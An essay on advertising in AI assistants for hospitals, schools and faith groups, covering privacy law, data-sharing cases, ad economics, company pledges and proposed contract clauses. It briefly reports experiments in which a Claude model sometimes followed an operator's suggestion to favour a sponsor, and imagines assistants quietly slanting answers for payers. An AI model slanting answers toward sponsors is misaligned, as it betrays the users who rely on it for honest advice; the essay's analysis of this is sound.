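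Suppose someone types "I haven't slept properly since my dad died." If he tells a nurse, she can tell the doctor and put it in his notes as part of his care. If he tells a school tutor, the tutor can ask a teacher to extend a deadline and perhaps alert the school counsellor. If he tells a chaplain, the chaplain should tell almost nobody. Many people would call it a betrayal if the chaplain told the doctor, although the nurse was right to do so. So who else may be told depends on more than how sensitive the information is.

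None of these three listeners should use what he said about his father to sell him a mattress, a revision course or a memorial stone. He told them because he wanted care, teaching or comfort, and a sale serves none of those purposes.

The answer is much less clear for a general chatbot, because people use it as a search engine, a doctor, a friend and a shop. Nissenbaum recommends looking for the closest match in function. She compares searching the web to doing research in a library, and libraries keep their readers' records strictly confidential. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT's free plan is openly funded by advertising, so its users are more like newspaper readers.

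Diamantis expects companies to win arguments of this kind. He imagines Google telling a judge that its users are consumers of its services, or even products for its advertisers, and he thinks the theory gives the judge no neutral way to choose. He also warns that a practice that survives in court can become part of the norms judges apply in later cases. If people got used to advertisements beside questions about their illnesses, those advertisements might become acceptable under contextual integrity. This problem is serious for the general chatbot but much less so for the nurse, whose duty of confidence is far older than computers and is written into law.

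Nissenbaum borrows an argument from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that healthcare, education and religion are subject to their own standards even when people pay for them privately. By that argument, an AI tutor funded by advertising is still subject to the standards of education.

The theory doesn't quite fit the case of the gambling card, because a flow is a movement of information from one party to another, and the woman's question never left the parish. Nissenbaum would probably answer that organisations should divide up information by the setting in which people gave it, regardless of who owns the database. The part of the parish's system that answers questions about sin and the part that sells cards would then count as separate recipients. That division looks artificial if one program does both jobs, and it is simpler to say that the parish broke the condition on which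 she spoke.

These norms also protect institutions. Nissenbaum quotes Andrew Mellon, the US Treasury secretary, who said in 1925 that filing a truthful tax return was "like confiding in one's lawyer", because the information stopped with the government. Similarly, a patient who expects his answers to trigger advertisements might not mention how much he drinks. This effect is plausible, but Nissenbaum doesn't measure it.

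### What the law covers

US law protects health data better than student or religious data. Under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the 1996 health insurance law, a hospital needs a patient's written authorisation to use or disclose their information for most kinds of marketing. There are exceptions for face-to-face conversations, gifts of little value and some reminders about drugs the patient already takes.

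The rule covers uses of information as well as disclosures, so it applies even if no information leaves the hospital. The manufacturer pays the heart patient's hospital, which reads his question to pick his card, so the hospital would probably need his authorisation. In general, it could not refuse to treat him if he didn't agree. If it showed the same card to everybody who opened the app, it would not be using anything he had told it, and the rule would probably not apply.

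Nissenbaum doubts that consent protects people well online, but she explains why it works better in hospitals. Patients who sign a form before an operation seldom understand all the risks. They sign because they trust the doctors' training, the licensing boards and the professional codes. Most websites lack comparable safeguards, so users have only the privacy notice to rely on. A short notice leaves out important details, such as who the company's business partners are, and hardly anyone reads a complete one.

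Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it. The law binds only care providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and their contractors, so it does not protect the grieving man's sentence if he types it into a consumer app. Washington State passed a law in 2023 to fill part of this gap, and Nevada has a similar one. Washington's law requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than they need to provide the service a person asked for, and it lets people sue.

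For schoolchildren, the main protections come from the states. California passed a law in 2014 that bars school software companies from using what they learn about pupils to target advertising at them, and dozens of states have since passed similar laws. The federal children's privacy rule (COPPA) covers only children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended it in 2025 to require companies to get a parent's separate consent before passing a child's information to third parties, unless doing so is integral to the service. Companies had until April 2026 to comply.

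California has since extended its protections to university students. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026), the new chapter on higher education takes effect on 1 July 2027. AB 1159 also bars companies from training AI on identifiable student data, limits how they may use information such as immigration status and sexual health, and lets students and parents sue. The group sponsored the bill, so it is not neutral, but it has a good argument for allowing lawsuits, which is that there had been only one public enforcement action in the decade since California began protecting schoolchildren's data.

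AB 1159 covers companies that know their product serves an educational purpose and have designed or marketed it for that purpose. A homework platform clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether ChatGPT does when a lecturer tells her class to use it. OpenAI does promote its Study Mode to students, though.

Religious confidences have much stronger protection in Europe than in the United States. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts data revealing religious belief in the same special class as health data, which companies may process only with explicit consent or on another listed ground. A church may handle its members' data for its own legitimate activities, but it needs their consent to pass the data to outsiders. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people on such data, even with their consent. However, the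 act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public at their request, which fits Facebook but not a private conversation with a chatbot.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The First Amendment restrains the government rather than companies. Clergy privilege keeps confessions out of court, but it doesn't stop an app from using one to choose an advertisement. Many states now have general privacy laws, and most of these treat data about religious belief as sensitive and require consent to process it. Maryland forbids companies to sell such data. But many of these laws exempt non-profit organisations, so they may not apply to a parish.

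| | Health | Education | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main US protection | HIPAA: written authorisation for most marketing uses | State bans on targeting pupils; COPPA for children under 13 | No federal equivalent; consent under many state privacy laws |
| Who must comply | Care providers, insurers and their contractors | Mostly companies that make products for schools | Mostly larger businesses, often not churches |
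| Main gap | Consumer apps and chatbots | In some states, advertising based on the current session | States without such a law; many non-profit bodies |
| EU protection | Special class of data under the GDPR | Ban on platforms' profiled advertising to minors | Special class of data; ban on platforms' advertising that profiles people by belief |

### Cases so far

Most of the known cases involve data that left the organisation, perhaps partly because outsiders can detect such transfers. A researcher can watch a hospital's website send information to Facebook, but she can't see what a company does with confidential information on its own servers.

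BetterHelp, an online counselling company, asked new customers to fill in a questionnaire about their mental health and promised to keep the answers private. In March 2023 the FTC announced that BetterHelp would pay $7.8 million to settle charges that it had passed customers' email addresses and health information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. In one campaign, according to the FTC, BetterHelp gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had previously been in therapy so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's advertisements to similar people. The company also ran versions of its service for Christians and for teenagers, so it held medical confidences, religious ones and those of teenagers.

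The FTC's case against BetterHelp was mainly about the company breaking its promises and sharing people's health information. But the FTC also alleged that using this information without express consent was unfair, and that argument might apply even to a company that kept the data in-house. BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the argument.

Hospitals have shared data in a similar way, often apparently without much thought. A tracking pixel is code that sends the company that supplied it a record of what visitors do on a website. In June 2022 the news organisation The Markup found Facebook's pixel on the websites of 33 of *Newsweek*'s top 100 American hospitals. On one of them, clicking the button to book an appointment sent Facebook the doctor's name and the search term used to find her, "pregnancy termination". Advocate Aurora Health, a Midwestern hospital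 group, told up to three million patients in October 2022 that its pixels might have exposed their information, and it later agreed to pay about $12.2 million to settle a lawsuit.

Federal health officials warned hospitals about tracking pixels in December 2022, but in June 2024 a judge in Texas threw out the part of their guidance that treated some visits to a hospital's public web pages as protected health information. So the law protects a patient who logs in to the hospital's portal better than one who reads its public page on heart failure.

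In the best-known religious case, Vice's technology site Motherboard reported in November 2020 that Muslim Pro, an app that tells users when to pray and which way to face, was sending their locations to a data broker called X-Mode. X-Mode's customers included US military contractors. The app had more than 98 million downloads, and its makers said they would end the arrangement. In January 2024 the FTC barred X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling sensitive location data, including data on visits to places of worship, but the company paid no fine. The contractors were not advertisers, but the case shows that location data people share to get prayer times can reach buyers far removed from the app once the app sells data.

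Advertisers can also target churchgoers who have typed nothing. In geofencing, a company draws a virtual boundary around a building, buys data on the phones inside it and later sends advertisements to their owners. Ahead of the 2020 election, the advocacy group CatholicVote said it had identified 199,241 Catholics in Wisconsin who had been to church at least three times in the previous 90 days. Contextual integrity explains why these people might object even though anyone standing outside could have seen them go in to Mass, since a neighbour who sees them at the door doesn't keep a list for a political campaign.

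### Advertising chosen from the current conversation

Privacy laws developed in response to tracking, in which advertisers followed people across websites and built profiles of them over months. Legislators generally regarded advertising that matched the page, such as an ad for running shoes beside an article about marathons, as the harmless alternative, and several laws exempt it.

Illinois's student privacy law defines targeted advertising as advertising selected from information gathered or inferred over time. The definition excludes an advertisement that responds to a pupil's current visit or request, provided the company doesn't keep the record to target later advertisements. Virginia's general privacy law has a similar exemption for advertisements that match someone's current search. Under COPPA, a company may use the identifier of a child's device without asking a parent if it does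 so to show advertising that matches the page.

These exemptions made sense for web pages, because an article about marathons reveals little about any one reader. In a conversation, the "context" used to choose an ad is often something the user has said in confidence. If the fourteen-year-old gets six equations wrong and an ad for a tutoring company immediately appears, his school's assistant has used his mistakes to sell to him. In Illinois this could well be legal if the company running the assistant kept no record of the exchange.

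ChatGPT's advertising largely works this way, and OpenAI says users who switch off personalisation will still see advertisements matched to their current chat.

Legal definitions of targeted advertising can produce odd results. To promote its own products, OpenAI tells marketing partners such things as whether someone has signed up for the free plan. It acknowledges that this counts as targeted advertising under some state laws, and people can opt out. An assistant that showed a woman an ad for a debt adviser because she asked about gambling might fall outside the same definitions, although it would have used far more private information.

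Laws that protect certain kinds of information, regardless of how a company uses it, may still apply. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR's rule on special categories of data has an exemption for information from the current conversation. State laws that require consent to process data about religious belief might also cover a sentence that the software reads once and discards, but this is unsettled.

The word "current" can also cover months of conversation, because people can return to the same ChatGPT thread for that long. Such a thread may hold as much about them as a tracking profile. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*, published in November 2024, described a planned feature of Microsoft's Copilot that would take account of the whole session, not only the latest question.

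A click can also reveal part of the conversation to the advertiser. Advertisers can't read the chats, but OpenAI lets them add a tracking tag to their web links. If the brace maker used a separate tag for its advertisement to people recovering from joint surgery, it could guess what anyone who arrived through that link had been talking about. The guess could be wrong because the advertiser's context hints don't guarantee where an advertisement appears.

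Advertising matched to the conversation still has advantages over tracking. It needs no stored profile that someone could steal, and the card for the debt adviser need not keep appearing on other sites the woman visits for the next month. A parish that has to choose between the two should choose the first. But the woman objected to the use of what she said, not to a stored profile. Only advertising that ignores what she said, like the fixed list of supporters on the parish's opening page, avoids her objection altogether.

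### Medical records in ChatGPT

Within a single year, OpenAI changed how it separates medical information from the rest of ChatGPT. On 7 January 2026, it announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space where people could connect their medical records. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* said that this version would carry no advertisements, OpenAI would not use health information for advertising, and nothing from the space would flow back into ordinary chats. This was close to what Nissenbaum recommends, because it divided information by setting within one company.

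According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), testers had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the space, elsewhere in ChatGPT, often because the subject came up while they were doing something else, like planning a meal. So when OpenAI opened the feature to American adults on 23 July, it let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. It promised not to use the records, or "conversations that use" them, to target advertisements. At first ChatGPT asked before each use unless the user chose otherwise. Since September, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which by default allows "low-risk actions".

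OpenAI makes a narrower promise in its *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026. It says that it does not target advertisements based on data synced from connected accounts, but the notice does not extend this promise to conversations that use the data. OpenAI also says that, depending on the user's settings, it may use those conversations to improve its models, which it had ruled out in July.

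This could matter in an ordinary chat. Suppose the heart patient has connected his records and asks ChatGPT where to take his sister for dinner. It suggests a restaurant with low-salt dishes because of his heart failure. OpenAI says that "personalized model responses" and memories can inform advertisements when personalisation is on. ChatGPT's reply could therefore influence which advertisements he sees, even though the synced record behind it would not be used to select them.

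There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and its rule against advertisements in conversations about personal health might well prevent it. But the rule applies only if OpenAI's systems classify a question about dinner as a conversation about his heart.

HIPAA wouldn't help him, because it doesn't cover consumer products like this one. When someone shares a hospital record with ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not ChatGPT's. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, calls that loss of protection dangerous. *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), which quotes her, adds that no federal rule like the one binding hospitals stops OpenAI from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser. OpenAI says that it doesn't sell personal data, and the BetterHelp case suggests that the FTC could act if it broke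 that promise. But OpenAI can rewrite the promise, and its notice says only that it "may" contact users about important changes.

The heart patient can reduce the risk by switching off personalised advertising, or avoid it by using a Temporary Chat or paying for a plan without advertisements.

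## The case for advertising: free access and useful information

Defenders of advertising start with people who can't afford a plan without advertisements. If the heart patient is one of them, he may have to choose between an assistant with advertisements and no assistant at all. Defenders add that some advertisements tell people things they need to know, and that adults can decide for themselves whether to put up with the rest.

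### What advertisers pay for each clinician

OpenEvidence says it wants to serve all health professionals equally and for free, whether they work at large, wealthy institutions or small practices, and that advertisements cover the cost. This is a serious argument, because even a cheap subscription involves budgets and approvals, and puts off occasional users. As MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* explains, doctors can sign up for OpenEvidence directly, without waiting for their hospital's IT department. A nurse in a two-doctor practice can therefore use the same tool as a professor at a teaching hospital. If it leads her to check a dose she would otherwise have guessed, that benefit has to be weighed against any subtle harm from the advertising.

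Pennic quotes Michael Roebuck, who oversees medical information systems at Hurley Medical Center, a safety-net hospital in Flint, Michigan. After almost 30 years of introducing new tools there, he singled out OpenEvidence as having "far exceeded expectations". Companies choose flattering quotations for product launches, but hospitals like his have little money for software.

Early in 2026 MedCity News reported that OpenEvidence had revenue of more than $100 million a year and 757,000 registered clinicians, or about $132 per clinician. The revenue figure was a run rate, which projects recent income over a full year, and it was probably already too low. Sacra's *OpenEvidence* estimates that the rate had reached $150 million by the end of 2025, or about $198 per clinician. By July 2026 it was around $300 million, according to an unnamed source cited in PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence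 Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026). Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive, had by then put its number of US clinicians at 860,000, so advertisers were paying about $349 a year for each.

UpToDate, a rival reference service, starts at $579 a year for an individual professional, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The advanced clinical solution with simplified CME*. The advertisers' $349 is about 60% of that.

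Serving a clinician may cost much less than $349 a year. Sacra puts OpenEvidence's gross margin at 90%, which implies a direct cost of about $35. That excludes most salaries and the cost of developing the models. PYMNTS's source said the company was only breaking even on cash flow, with some of its spending going to train models for new tasks. A simpler tool would probably need less money, but outsiders can't tell how much less.

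OpenEvidence reported 30 million questions and consultations in May, and its July revenue was about $25 million. If nearly all of that revenue came from advertising, drug companies and other advertisers paid roughly 80 cents per question, and more than that per advertisement if, as the company says, most questions carry none. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different months. Drug companies would be unlikely to spend this much on a few seconds of doctors' attention unless they expected to earn more from the extra prescriptions. Patients, insurers and public health programmes buy those drugs, so they eventually supply much of the money that keeps the tool free for doctors.

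### Who else could pay

Hospitals could pay instead of advertisers. Paying $349 for each of its 9,000 doctors would cost Mount Sinai about $3.1 million a year, a modest sum for a health system of that size. But according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature*, Mount Sinai, Cedars-Sinai and Sutter Health were all using the version of OpenEvidence with advertisements in the spring of 2026. The access argument can't easily explain why such large health systems need drug companies to pay. Shaun Miller of Cedars-Sinai defended the arrangement by comparing it to advertising in medical journals, and didn't say that the hospital couldn't afford an alternative.

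Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that OpenEvidence was "pioneering a non-ad-supported" model for large health systems that wanted one. This would be an extra product for some customers, and he gave no sign that the free version would lose its advertisements. The company has good reason to keep them. One of its investors told MedCity News that drug companies' digital advertising in the United States was worth $20–25 billion a year, so $300 million is only 1.2–1.5% of the market. Someone has to pay for the company's free December offer, so a hospital that accepts it should ask whether it is the model Nadler described.

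Professional bodies can also pay for reference tools. The American College of Physicians gives its members the reference service DynaMedex, including an AI search tool, at no extra charge. The college also oversees peer review of some of the content. This works well for members but doesn't help non-members, such as a nurse in a two-doctor practice.

Companies can also charge people according to their means. Isabel Healthcare's *Individual Pricing* lists a diagnostic tool at $199 a year, with half off in poorer countries and a $49 rate for students. DynaMedex's *Welcome to Advanced Clinical Decision Support* lists a student price of $149.

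Governments could pay for everyone's access. The US government already runs PubMed, a free index of medical research, and $300 million a year is small compared with the $8 billion that companies spent on advertising drugs to the American public in 2024. A publicly funded tool would have its own conflicts of interest, because the government also pays for many of the drugs and might want doctors to prescribe cheaper ones.

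Letting drug companies pay is quicker and simpler than any of these options. But advertisers pay most to reach people who can prescribe expensive drugs. They have much less reason to pay to reach a clinic in a poor country whose patients could never afford those drugs, although that clinic may need a free tool more than anyone in Los Angeles. Isabel Healthcare's discount is aimed at such places.

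The access argument looks weaker for schools. ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year by August 2026. If 200 million people saw the advertisements, which is only an assumption, that would be $5 per person. A district with 10,000 pupils would then bring in about $50,000 a year, less than it costs to employ one teacher. Tutoring companies might pay several times the average to reach pupils, but even five times the average would be only $25 per pupil. Many districts could find that much elsewhere, and if the assistant costs much more, advertising won't cover it. Google already supplies Gemini to schools without advertisements.

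### Poorer users, more advertisements

Even if advertising widens access, critics can object that it creates one service for the rich and another for the poor. ChatGPT already works this way, since even people who pay $8 a month for the Go plan see advertisements. In an audit, Friedler and colleagues found more advertisements on accounts associated with poorer neighbourhoods. OpenEvidence could develop the same divide if large hospital groups buy the version without advertising and small practices keep the free one.

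The usual reply is that without advertising there may be no service. If a woman without a family doctor gets a sound answer with an advertisement below it, taking the answer away makes her worse off without making her any more equal to people who can pay. This reply is strong where advertising keeps the service going, but much weaker at Cedars-Sinai.

It also matters what poorer users get less of. A public clinic may reasonably have older chairs and more posters than a private one, but it would be wrong for its doctors to take money from drug companies for each prescription. A labelled ad card that doesn't affect the AI's answer is more like the posters, while a sponsored recommendation is more like the payments to doctors. The lack of a better-funded alternative doesn't make such recommendations acceptable.

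Doctors get OpenEvidence for free, while any harm its advertisements do to treatment falls on their patients. If small practices keep the advertisements and large hospital groups pay to remove them, the chance that a patient's doctor sees drug advertising will depend on where the patient lives and who insures them. Patients will probably never know whether their doctors see it.

### When a drug advertisement does good

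An advertisement can help people who don't know that their condition is treatable. Depression is a good test, because many people who have it never see a doctor about it. In *Promoting Wellness or Waste?*, Shapiro (2022) measured how television advertising for antidepressants affected Americans. He compared places on either side of the borders between television markets. Shapiro explains that neighbors across a border have similar weather and job markets, but they may see different amounts of advertising. A simple comparison of places with more and less advertising could mislead, because companies may advertise more where more people are depressed.

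Shapiro found that a 10% increase in advertising raised new prescriptions by 0.3%, or $32 million, and that the reduction in absence from work that followed was worth about $770 million. Taken at face value, that is about $24 less in lost work for every extra dollar of prescriptions. Shapiro found no effect on prices, the use of generic drugs, adverse effects or how many patients failed to keep up their treatment.

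*Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals* (Shapiro, 2018) found that advertising one antidepressant also increased demand for its rivals, because it brought new patients into treatment, as a public health campaign might.

Alpert, Lakdawalla and Sood (2023) reached a similar result by another method. When Medicare, the US health programme for older people, began to cover prescription drugs, advertising rose most in areas with many older people. Younger people in those areas also saw more of it, although the new benefit wasn't for them. Many more of these younger people started treatment, and patients took their medicines more reliably. Use of unadvertised generic drugs also rose.

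Both methods avoid the main weakness of studies that compare patients who ask for an advertised drug with those who don't. Their results are good evidence that drug advertising can bring people into treatment.

The direction of the result is more believable than the precise figure of $770 million. If an average new prescription cost $100, the $32 million would represent 320,000 prescriptions, and each would have to prevent about $2,400 of absence, or 12 days off for someone earning $200 a day. Treatment might well do that for a severely depressed person, but it is a lot for an average patient. More visits to therapists can't explain it, because Shapiro found no increase. One estimate in the online appendix to *Promoting Wellness or Waste?*, for the additional effect on workers who are often absent, is about twice its standard error, so it is barely distinguishable from zero.

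Many doctors think the harms outweigh these benefits. Chicago Booth's *How Drug Ads Can Help Patients Get Access to Treatment*, published by the business school where Shapiro works, acknowledges that the country's largest doctors' group has called for an end to advertising prescription drugs to the public because, the group says, it raises costs and puts patients at risk. The 2020 review of patients' requests supports their view, since doctors regarded nearly half of the resulting prescriptions as potentially inappropriate. Public Citizen cites a 2002 FDA survey in which 58% of patients said advertisements made drugs look better than they were.

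Both sides can be right, because workers can gain on average even if many of them took a drug they didn't need. An earlier version of *Promoting Wellness or Waste?* hints at this, reporting that advertising slightly lowered the rate at which patients refilled their prescriptions, particularly among those who stood to gain least from treatment. The findings on cost also may not apply to other illnesses. If the heart patient's injection costs thousands of dollars and cheap tablets would do, one needless prescription wastes far more money than an unnecessary month of a generic antidepressant.

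The evidence from television may also have limited relevance to AI assistants. A television advertisement can reach a depressed man who has never thought of seeing a doctor. The card in the hospital's assistant reaches a man who is already asking about cholesterol drugs, so it is more likely to move him from one drug to another than to bring him into treatment. A good answer from the assistant will mention the injection without payment if it is a good option for him, so the card adds little in that case. The card may do harm if the answer leaves the injection out because it doesn't suit him.

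The argument that advertising provides useful information is stronger when the assistant lacks that information. An advertisement could tell a patient what the assistant's answer couldn't, such as that a rehabilitation class opened last week and still has places, or that a trial is looking for people with exactly his condition. Advertisements may also inform a doctor asking about a field outside her own, although OpenEvidence's answers should already cover published research on a new drug.

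### Whether adults can simply agree to it

People accept advertising in exchange for free services all the time, and it would be patronising to assume that they don't know what they are doing. A doctor who prefers a few seconds of advertising to a bill of $579 is making a sensible choice about her own time. As Nadler told MedCity News, she would have to wait for the answer anyway, and the advertisement disappears when the answer arrives. Anyone who wants to forbid the arrangement has to explain why they know better than she does. (A sceptic might add that the company now has less reason to shorten the wait, but nobody has shown that it has slowed anything down.)

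The advertiser is paying for a chance to change what the doctor prescribes, not for her time. She can accept the advertisements for herself, but not for her patient, who hasn't heard of the arrangement and gets no share of the saving. The autonomy argument is therefore much more convincing when someone uses ChatGPT for his own purposes than when a doctor uses an assistant to treat him.

Agreement also counts for less if it rests on a mistake. In a survey cited by Public Citizen, half of respondents believed the government had to approve drug advertisements in advance, and 43% thought companies could advertise only "completely safe" drugs. Someone who believed either would think they were accepting a harmless nuisance. The survey is more than twenty years old, though, and people may be better informed now.

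The argument is even harder to make for institutions. The heart patient can choose among consumer assistants, but his hospital chose its own assistant for him, and a school chooses for children who couldn't validly agree in any case. Hospitals make many decisions on their patients' behalf, including which brand of bandage to buy, and a defender of advertising could say that accepting ads is another. The hospital would then have to show that the advertising was also for the patients' benefit. It might be able to do so if the money paid for an assistant that patients needed and that nobody else would fund.

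### Promises not to advertise

Some developers have rejected or limited advertising, which shows that there are other ways to pay for an assistant. Rumage (2026), in *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?*, compared the main companies' positions on advertising shortly before ChatGPT's advertisements began.

| Company | Public position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advertisements never influence ChatGPT's answers; none for children | Advertisements on the Free and Go plans; changes to the list of excluded topics |
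| Google | "No plans" for advertisements in the Gemini app | Advertisements in AI Overviews and AI Mode; a change of plan |
| Anthropic | No advertisements in Claude | Probably, products that other companies build on its models |
| OpenEvidence | Advertisers never influence the answers | Advertisements while the answer loads; a change of policy at any time |

Google's position that it has no plans for advertisements in Gemini is the weakest of these promises, because plans can change. Google took that position after the trade magazine Adweek reported in December 2025 that the company had talked to advertising clients about putting advertisements in Gemini during 2026. A Google vice president disputed the report and repeated the denial a month later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, distinguished search, where users make clear what they want, from an assistant, which is supposed to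 work on the user's behalf. That distinction is close to the argument from divided loyalty, though he also said that his team was thinking "very carefully" about the subject.

Anthropic went further, saying that advertisements would be "incompatible with what we want Claude to be". The company sells its models to businesses and ran advertisements attacking OpenAI's decision, so it would lose customers' goodwill if it changed its mind. But the pledge concerns Anthropic's own product, and a hospital that builds an assistant on a Claude model shouldn't assume that it is covered. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes followed an operator's suggestion to favour a sponsor.

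None of these public statements prevents a company from openly changing its policy. BetterHelp got into trouble for breaking its promises, but a company that announces a new policy before following it is much safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". According to Rumage, OpenAI announced its advertisements less than two years later.

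Financial pressure makes such changes more likely. Rumage reports that OpenAI had $20 billion in annual recurring revenue in 2025 and planned to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Its advertising revenue of $1 billion a year would cover less than 1% of that, so the company has a strong incentive to increase it. A hospital or school that relies on a promise of no advertising should get it written into a contract, at a price that makes the service worth providing without advertising revenue.

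## Rules for AI in hospitals, schools and places of worship

A contract that prohibits "advertising" may still not cover things such as a sponsor's line in the system prompt or an advertisement on a web page that the model reads. Before settling the wording, a hospital or school has to decide what kind of rule it wants. A disclosure rule requires a label on every paid message. A topic rule keeps paid messages out of conversations about subjects such as illness. A setting rule keeps them out of any assistant that an institution provides or endorses. A duty of loyalty requires whoever runs the assistant to put the user's interests first.

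Suppose someone has paid to influence each of these three people: a heart patient who asks his hospital's AI assistant about cholesterol tablets, a fourteen-year-old who gets his equations wrong on his school's AI tutor, and a woman at home who asks her diocese's prayer app what her church teaches about divorce.

| Rule | Hospital assistant | School tutor | Faith app at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals a hidden sponsor but allows the labelled card | Allows a labelled advertisement that the boy can't avoid | Helps only if the label shows which part of the teaching someone paid for |
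| Topic | Stops the card beside health questions but perhaps not beside one about dinner | Does not cover algebra | Works if the list of topics includes religion |
| Setting | Stops the card whatever the question | Stops it whatever the question | Covers the diocese's app but not a start-up's |
| Loyalty | Covers subtle slanting, which is hard to prove | Covers slanted marking, which is hard to prove | Leaves courts unable to judge what serves a believer |

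Disclosure is the minimum, because people can't allow for a payment they don't know about. It works much better for an ad on a separate card than for influence spread through a conversation. In *Advertising is Coming to AI. It’s Going to Be a Disaster*, Barcay (2025), who runs the Center for Humane Technology, imagines a 22-year-old who asks a chatbot how to impress at a job interview and gets advice about clothes. If the chatbot has learned to bring up clothes because fashion retailers generate more revenue than career counsellors, no single sentence is the advertisement, so it is unclear what to label. Barcay doesn't show that any assistant does this.

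*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* sorts commercial influence into four tiers: naming a product, framing a subject, steering what the user does next, and shaping preferences over time. Existing systems and most proposed designs are in the first tier, which is the easiest to label. But even a perfect label wouldn't help the boy much, because he has to look at the advertisement to finish his homework.

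A rule that bars advertising by topic can protect people when no institution is involved. OpenAI's exclusions, for example, may help someone who asks ChatGPT about a lump. However, software has to classify every conversation and will sometimes be wrong. If a hospital's patients had 10,000 sensitive conversations a month and the software recognised 95% of them, the other 500 could still carry ads.

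A setting rule doesn't need such software. It depends on who provides the assistant rather than where the user is, so it covers the diocese's app even when the woman uses it in her kitchen. It also has to cover tools that an institution endorses but doesn't provide, or a lecturer could get round it by telling students to open free accounts. It doesn't cover ChatGPT on the woman's own phone, or an assistant her doctor has chosen for himself.

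A strict rule for these settings would also forbid some fairly harmless things, such as a parish thanking its supporters. The parish could instead list their names on a separate page that doesn't change with what people ask. A more serious gap is that the rule wouldn't cover payments for things other than advertising. A drug company could pay the salaries of two cardiology nurses, and the hospital could then become slow to update an AI answer about the company's drug.

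A duty of loyalty would cover both that delay and a tutor that tells too many pupils they need extra help, but a breach would be hard to prove. The hospital could say that it was checking the new trial carefully, and it could defend the labelled card by saying that the injection suits the patient. Restricting the payment without requiring proof of bad advice, as medicine does, would work here too.

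Loyalty is hardest to define for the faith app, because the woman, her bishop and the lay movement that paid for the answer might all disagree about what is good for her. A more practical rule would require the app to give her the answer it would have given if nobody had paid.

The setting rule is the best starting point for an institution's own assistant because it is simple and protects both the patient and the boy. A narrow duty of loyalty can then address influence that involves no visible advertisement.

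### What to put in a contract

An institution can adopt these rules through its contract with a supplier, without waiting for new laws. Five clauses would cover most of what it needs:

1. Paid placement: The supplier will show no advertising in the service. It will accept nothing of value for mentioning, omitting, ranking or describing any product, organisation, cause or belief in an answer.
2. The supplier's own products: The service will not promote anything that the supplier or its affiliates sell, unless the user asks about it.
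3. Changes of terms: No change that affects advertising, or the use of conversations for advertising, will apply until the institution agrees in writing. If the supplier withdraws these terms, it will continue to honour them for twelve months.
4. Subcontractors: The supplier will require every company that provides a model, tool or source of information for the service to follow clauses 1 and 2. It will give the institution a current list of these companies and answer for their breaches.
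5. Audit: The institution may test the service at any time without notice and publish the results. The supplier will provide the system prompt, a record of the outside material the model read during the tests, and a version of the service without promotional material.

The first clause mentions beliefs because the lay movement isn't selling a product. It mentions omissions because a sponsor might pay to keep a rival's drug out of an answer.

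The second clause is necessary because a supplier can promote its own products without anyone paying it. For instance, a company that makes a school's AI tutor might also sell exam courses. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* treats this self-preference separately from paid advertising and from manipulation by outsiders. It suggests competition law for self-preference, disclosure for paid advertising and better security against manipulation. A school can simply forbid self-promotion in its contract.

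Twelve months' notice gives a school time to finish the year before switching mathematics software. The fourth clause may be the hardest to obtain, because a small supplier has little power over the large company whose model it uses. If the supplier can't get that company's agreement, it should at least say so before the hospital signs.

Ordinary damages may be small, since an honest advertisement might cause no measurable loss. The contract should therefore let the institution leave and recover its fees, and it could set a fixed payment for each breach. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment, so the payment should be related to the cost of investigating the breach and replacing the service.

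A single parish has little hope of negotiating any of this with a large AI company, but a diocese could negotiate for all its parishes, and school districts could buy together. Negotiating is hardest with free services, because the institution usually has to accept the standard terms or go without.

### What legislatures have done

Legislatures could protect institutions that lack bargaining power. In late August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 98 chatbot bills in 34 US states. But the laws that have passed have not focused on advertising. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four common themes: telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to suicidal users, and stopping chatbots from posing as professionals. All the laws except Hawaii's have exceptions for chatbots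 with business purposes or other narrow functions, so many institutional assistants may be exempt.

Utah is an exception. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, requires advertisements in a conversation to be clearly identified and bars suppliers from using what someone types to choose advertisements for them. A depressed man who confides in such a chatbot therefore has protection that the heart patient may lack.

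*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) proposes extending the second of these protections to users of all chatbots, whatever their age. The model bill would stop a provider from using a chat log to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise, or how to present it. A chat log includes what the user has just typed, so the bill, unlike many privacy laws, does not exempt the current conversation. It would protect the boy from an advertisement based on his mistakes but allow a fixed list of sponsors that everyone sees.

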